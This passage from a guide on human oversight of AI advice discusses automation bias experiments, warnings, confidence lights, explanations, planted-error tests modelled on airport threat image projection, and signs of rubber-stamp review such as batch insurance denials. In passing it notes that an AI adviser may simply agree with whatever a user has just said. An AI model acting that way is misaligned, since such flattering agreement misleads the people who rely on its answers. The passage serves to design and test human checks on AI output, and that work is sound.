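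Agreeing on this beforehand matters because research can increase confidence without improving the answer. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who searches for "thin walls are not load-bearing" will find pages that support that claim. When the dispute is about a document, the arbiter should trace the claim to the original, not to another summary.

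If the evidence supports the minority, the arbiter should follow it however many advisers disagree. The arbiter can also show the finding to the advisers who were wrong and ask whether it changes their answer. A good reason for keeping the old answer, such as a second beam that the couple had overlooked, is worth checking. Agreement at that stage proves little, because an AI adviser may accept whatever the user has just told it.

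**The dispute should go to an expert if no such evidence is within reach.** The couple may be unable to lift the floor, or may find that the joists run parallel to the wall and still not know what it supports. They should then hire a structural engineer who has no stake in the building work and ask, "What does this wall support?" Once the engineer has answered, they can mention the earlier opinions and ask about anything that still seems inconsistent.

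When a decision cannot wait for the expert, the arbiter should compare the harm each mistake could do and choose the option that is easier to reverse. If the couple treat an ordinary partition as load-bearing, they lose some time and perhaps the price of an unnecessary beam. If they treat a load-bearing wall as an ordinary partition, the bedroom floor could collapse, so they should leave the wall in place until the engineer answers.

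## Designing and testing the human check

The couple with the doubtful wall can wait for an engineer, but an organisation that checks AI output every day needs a routine that catches errors and a test that shows whether it does. In a pension office, for example, an AI adviser might read each applicant's file and draft a letter stating the pension, and a clerk might check 40 drafts a day before the letters go out. If a draft leaves out two years of contributions and she misses it, the pensioner will get too little every month, perhaps for life.

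### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The clerk could read the file and note her own answer before she opens the draft. A short entry such as "31 years of contributions, no supplement" would be enough. Writing it first protects her from anchoring on the draft and shows the office what she would have decided alone.

People still give up their own answers, sometimes for poor reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then saw an AI's output and could revise their ratings. Some changed a rating because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. The pension office could therefore ask the clerk to name the page in the file that changed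 her mind.

Judging first can also make good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions made doctors more accurate if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The rule therefore suits decisions in which following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring right advice.

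An office that cannot do this extra work for every letter could apply the rule to one in ten, chosen at random. That would be enough to measure how often the draft improves or worsens the clerk's answer.

### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

A warning is easy to add, but its effect varies. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people sorted images of fictional tissue samples into healthy and diseased, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI system made recommendations for 60 samples and was wrong about ten, always on the same kind of sample. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without it.

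The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Wrong answers with the AI on | Wrong answers after it was off |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
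| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | A general warning of errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | The warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. The third experiment repeated the second with an extra group, and this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Warned participants still made about eight times as many mistakes as people who had no AI. In the first experiment, participants who saw the "20% wrong" wording did better for part of the task than those given no information, but the effects of the two wordings did not differ significantly.

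In the third experiment, more than four in five participants with AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. They had a general sense of the AI's accuracy but needed to know which recommendations were wrong. In the first experiment, people handled the AI's correct recommendations equally well with and without the warning, so it did no visible harm. An office can reasonably use such a warning but should not count it as a check.

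### Lights that mark doubtful cases

A cue attached to each case could supply what a general warning lacks. Qazi and colleagues tested such a cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted in June 2026. In their earlier trial, AI-trained doctors had scored lower with flawed advice. In the new one, they asked 72 AI-trained doctors to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases.

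The design's extra help consisted of a line at the top of the screen giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light beside each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. GPT-5.1 was therefore rating advice from its own model. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was exactly 100%.

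Doctors who saw the accuracy figure and the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the package helped, though the interval allows for a very small benefit. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot separate their effects. The score averages all six cases, three of which had planted errors. If the whole gain came from those three, it would be about 15 points on them, but some of it may have come from doctors following sound advice more readily.

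The light can be wrong, and a missing warning may do more harm than a false one. The British mammogram readers were much better at dismissing the software's false marks than at finding cancers it had left unmarked. Suppose the pension office's AI adviser makes errors in 50 of 1,000 drafts, and the clerk catches 60% of them without a light. With a light, she catches 90% of the errors in marked drafts, but she relaxes on unmarked drafts and catches only 20% of the errors there.

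| | No light | Light marks 80% of errors | Light marks 40% of errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors caught in marked drafts | | 36 | 18 |
| Errors caught in unmarked drafts | | 2 | 6 |
| Total caught, out of 50 | 30 | 38 | 24 |

On these figures, the light helps only if it marks more than about 57% of the errors. The office can test this on old drafts whose errors it already knows. It should also count false alarms. If the better light marks 10% of the correct drafts, 95 of its 135 marks are false alarms, and the clerk may start to ignore it.

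A light that depends on several AI models can also fail when they make the same mistake. Averaging their confidence ratings also hides some disagreement. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 100%, 98% and 80% would average about 93% and produce an orange light, even though one model's rating was only 80%. Using the lowest rating instead would turn the light red, but it would also cause more false alarms.

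*Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* describes a further risk, that a precise figure such as "AI content: 87%" may anchor a teacher's judgement before she has read the essay. The clerk would be safer with a light that showed her where to look, such as "check the years 1998 to 2003", than with one that indicated how confident she should be.

### When explanations help

The AI adviser could also explain each draft. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

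| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, an argument in favour of an answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4, so people judged slightly better overall. These figures support a milder conclusion than the paper's claim that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest with no explanation (47%) and lowest with arguments on both sides (41%). However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers,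 so each acceptance rate has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The advantage of two-sided arguments is therefore uncertain, particularly since Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from them.

When participants rated the full reasoning text as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they rated it as unhelpful. An organisation that chooses its explanations by asking staff which they like could end up with the most persuasive kind.

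A model can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and a reader who cannot check the steps can judge them by little more than how they sound. Palod and colleagues draw on Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

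The clerk in the pension office can only believe or doubt the explanation "the applicant has 29 qualifying years under the standard rules," but in a few minutes she can check a list of employers with dates and page numbers from the file. If the list skips from 1998 to 2001, she can see the gap.

Specialists have a better chance of checking the AI's reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 points more accurate than the group with no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and the ranked list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance.

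When the AI's top diagnosis and its reasoning were both wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave that diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% in the other two AI groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others.

Part of the step-by-step group's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a ranked list. The advantage remained after adjusting for this difference in accuracy, but it was not statistically significant in cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. A hospital should therefore test a format with its own doctors before relying on it.

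### Accountability, workload and training

Making the clerk personally accountable gives her a reason to look carefully, but it doesn't give her knowledge she lacks. Participants in an experiment by Palod and colleagues earned 25 cents for each correct judgement and still accepted about half of the wrong answers. Everyone had the same offer, so the experiment does not show whether the payment helped.

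Accountability can also push people towards agreeing with the AI. If the clerk can approve a draft with one click but must write a paragraph whenever she changes it, the extra work discourages changes. In an opinion article, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that oversight systems penalise the person with the authority to override. The office could ask for the same short reason for approvals and changes alike, or have a supervisor discuss a random sample of decisions that includes approvals.

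A workload limit should be based on how long a proper check takes. If the clerk needs nine minutes to compare a file with its draft and has six hours a day for reviews, she can check 40. If the office gives her 120, she has three minutes for each and may look for shortcuts. According to McClune, the news site 404 Media reported that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading.

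No experiment has established how many cases a reviewer should check each day, but an office can measure how many errors its reviewers catch at two different workloads and choose accordingly. Airport security relies partly on rotation. At the European airport studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), screeners changed position about every 20 minutes, so nobody watched X-ray images for a whole shift.

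Reviewers who cannot do the task need training, but being able to do it may not be enough to prevent AI from misleading them. Vicente and Matute's participants had to pass a practice test first, and those without AI were wrong only 4% of the time on samples that misled about a third of the people with it. Experience with a faulty system may not correct the problem either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

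A more promising kind of training would have the clerk review drafts that contain realistic errors and tell her after each one what she missed. Evidence that such feedback helps people work with AI is still tentative, but the exercise also measures how many errors she catches, which a lecture on automation bias does not.

### Why the override rate says little

The office's software already records how often the clerk changes a draft. Suppose 5% of drafts are wrong and she changes 5%. She may have found every error, or she may have picked drafts at random. In 1,000 drafts with 50 errors, a clerk who changed 50 at random would on average catch only 2.5 of the errors. If she also replaced correct figures with wrong ones in the other 47.5, about 95 wrong letters would go out, compared with 50 if nobody had checked.

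A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If it falls from 5% to 1% in a month, the AI may have improved or the clerk may have stopped reading. To tell which, the office needs cases where it knows the right answer.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors. A supervisor takes drafts she knows are correct and adds mistakes the AI adviser has made before, such as a dropped employer or a wrong date of birth. Some should be omissions, such as a missing supplement for a widow. The clerk knows the office plants errors, but not where they are.

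If she catches 42 of the 60 planted errors, her catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 82%. If the office had planted only ten and she had caught seven, the estimate would still be 70%, but the interval would be about 35% to 93%. With errors in 3% of her 40 daily drafts, the office would need about 50 working days to collect 60 results.

It also has to count the correct drafts she wrongly changes, since a clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found large differences in how often airport screeners raised alarms on bags without a planted threat. Some never did, while one did so for 19% of them. A few of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items.

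The result helps determine when review is worth its cost. In the publisher's case, a 70% catch rate gave a threshold loss of about $19,300. If the true rate is between 58% and 82%, the threshold is between about $16,500 and $23,300, which is precise enough for most decisions.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have planted errors for decades, using a technique called threat image projection. While a screener looks at the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, the software sometimes adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the software records whether she found it. Buser and colleagues report that airports usually do this with 1% to 4% of bags. Planted threats measure screeners' performance and also give them something to find when real threats are rare.

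Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of passing rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the planted-image score.

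However, the planted images were easier to spot than the real items. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the planted images. A clerk who catches 90% of planted errors may catch a smaller share of the AI's own errors, so the office should also have someone recheck a random sample of the letters she approves.

Tests that are too easy cannot distinguish good reviewers from poor ones. Hofer and Schwaninger correlated screeners' scores on odd days with their scores on even days. The correlation was only 0.33 after seven months for 333 screeners of cabin bags, who found almost everything, but 0.70 after one month for 74 screeners of checked bags, who had harder images. People may also recognise old test items, so the airport in Buser's study replaced at least a tenth of its images every year.

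A score needs more data when somebody's job depends on it. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. For decisions about individuals they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images per screener. Sixty planted errors can therefore give the pension office a rough idea of how well its check works, but they would be a poor basis for disciplining one clerk.

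Airports also prevent the test from interfering with security. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, she examines the image again without it, since the bag may also contain a real threat. Otherwise, staff search the bag. Missing a planted threat puts no one in danger because it exists only on the screen.

A planted error in a pension letter is more dangerous because the letter could be sent. The office should keep the original draft, mark the altered copy where the clerk cannot see the mark, and have the software block that copy from being sent, whatever she decides. As soon as she has decided, the software should reveal the planted error and show her the original to review. A hospital should run such tests on old cases if even a minute's delay could hurt a patient.

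### Signs of a nominal review

An auditor can sometimes tell that a review is nominal before planting any errors. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an example at the American health insurer Cigna. An algorithm checked whether the test or procedure in each claim was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. When it was not, company doctors signed the denials in batches, which one former Cigna doctor said takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

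Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that time, which is about 40 hours of work at that average, or about five years of work at five minutes per claim.

According to former employees, Cigna's doctors did not see patients' records. The company sent them monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found the test justified. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal such denials, so few appeals would have been weak evidence that the denials were right.

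Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care as a result. The algorithm was a simple matching list, but the same arrangement could be used with a far more capable AI adviser.

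| Sign | How an auditor can look for it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case | Compare the logged time with the time needed to read the file | The case is trivial, such as a duplicate form |
| No access to the file | Log in with the reviewer's account and try to open the evidence | The output already contains the original document |
| No power to change the result | Find recent changes and see whether they took effect | A second person must confirm changes, and does so promptly |
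| Penalties for disagreeing | Compare the work, approvals and bonuses attached to accepting and overriding | A high rate of false overrides has led to extra checks |

None of these signs depends on the reviewer's qualifications. Cigna's reviewers were doctors, but medical training is of little use to a reviewer who never sees the record. A long review time doesn't prove that the review was real, because a clerk can leave a file open during lunch. The logs can reveal reviews that were too quick to be real, but showing that the review works requires a test with known answers.

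### When the check fails the test

The office should decide what counts as failure before it sees the result. Suppose it will tolerate at most five wrong letters in 1,000, and the AI adviser makes 50 errors in 1,000 drafts. The clerk must then catch 90% of the errors. She caught 42 of 60, which is a clear failure because even the top of the interval is 82%. If she had needed to catch only 75%, the result would have been inconclusive and the office would have had to plant more errors.

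Someone should also recheck the letters that have already gone out, starting with the kinds of error the clerk missed most often. At a 70% catch rate, about 15 in every 1,000 of those letters are wrong. If she approved 8,000 last year, about 120 pensioners received a letter with an error.

To choose a remedy, the office has to find out why she missed them. It can repeat the test with one condition changed at a time.

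| Result of the further test | What to change |
|---|---|
| She catches enough errors when she has half as many drafts | Give her fewer cases |
| She misses them even with plenty of time, but a colleague catches them | Use another reviewer, and train her before she resumes |
| She gets the right answer from the file alone, but not after seeing the draft | Use another arrangement, such as separate judgements with a second clerk to settle disagreements |
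| Nobody catches enough, or checking takes longer than doing the work unaided | Stop using AI for that decision |

Suppose the clerk checks 20 drafts a day instead of 40 and catches 54 of 60 new planted errors, or 90%. The improvement is too large to attribute to chance, but the interval still runs from about 82% to 98%, so the office should keep testing. It now needs a second clerk for the other 20 drafts, and that salary is part of the cost of using the AI adviser.

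If her false overrides do more harm than her correct ones prevent, the office may do better to drop her review and audit a sample of decisions, provided the law allows software to decide. This would be reasonable for a routine change of address, but a bad choice for an award that nobody is likely to question for twenty years.

The office can make different choices for different kinds of letter. For example, the clerks might catch nearly all errors in ordinary retirement pensions but miss half the errors in pensions for widows and widowers, where the rules depend on two people's work histories. The office could then keep the AI adviser for ordinary pensions and have an experienced clerk calculate the others from the file.
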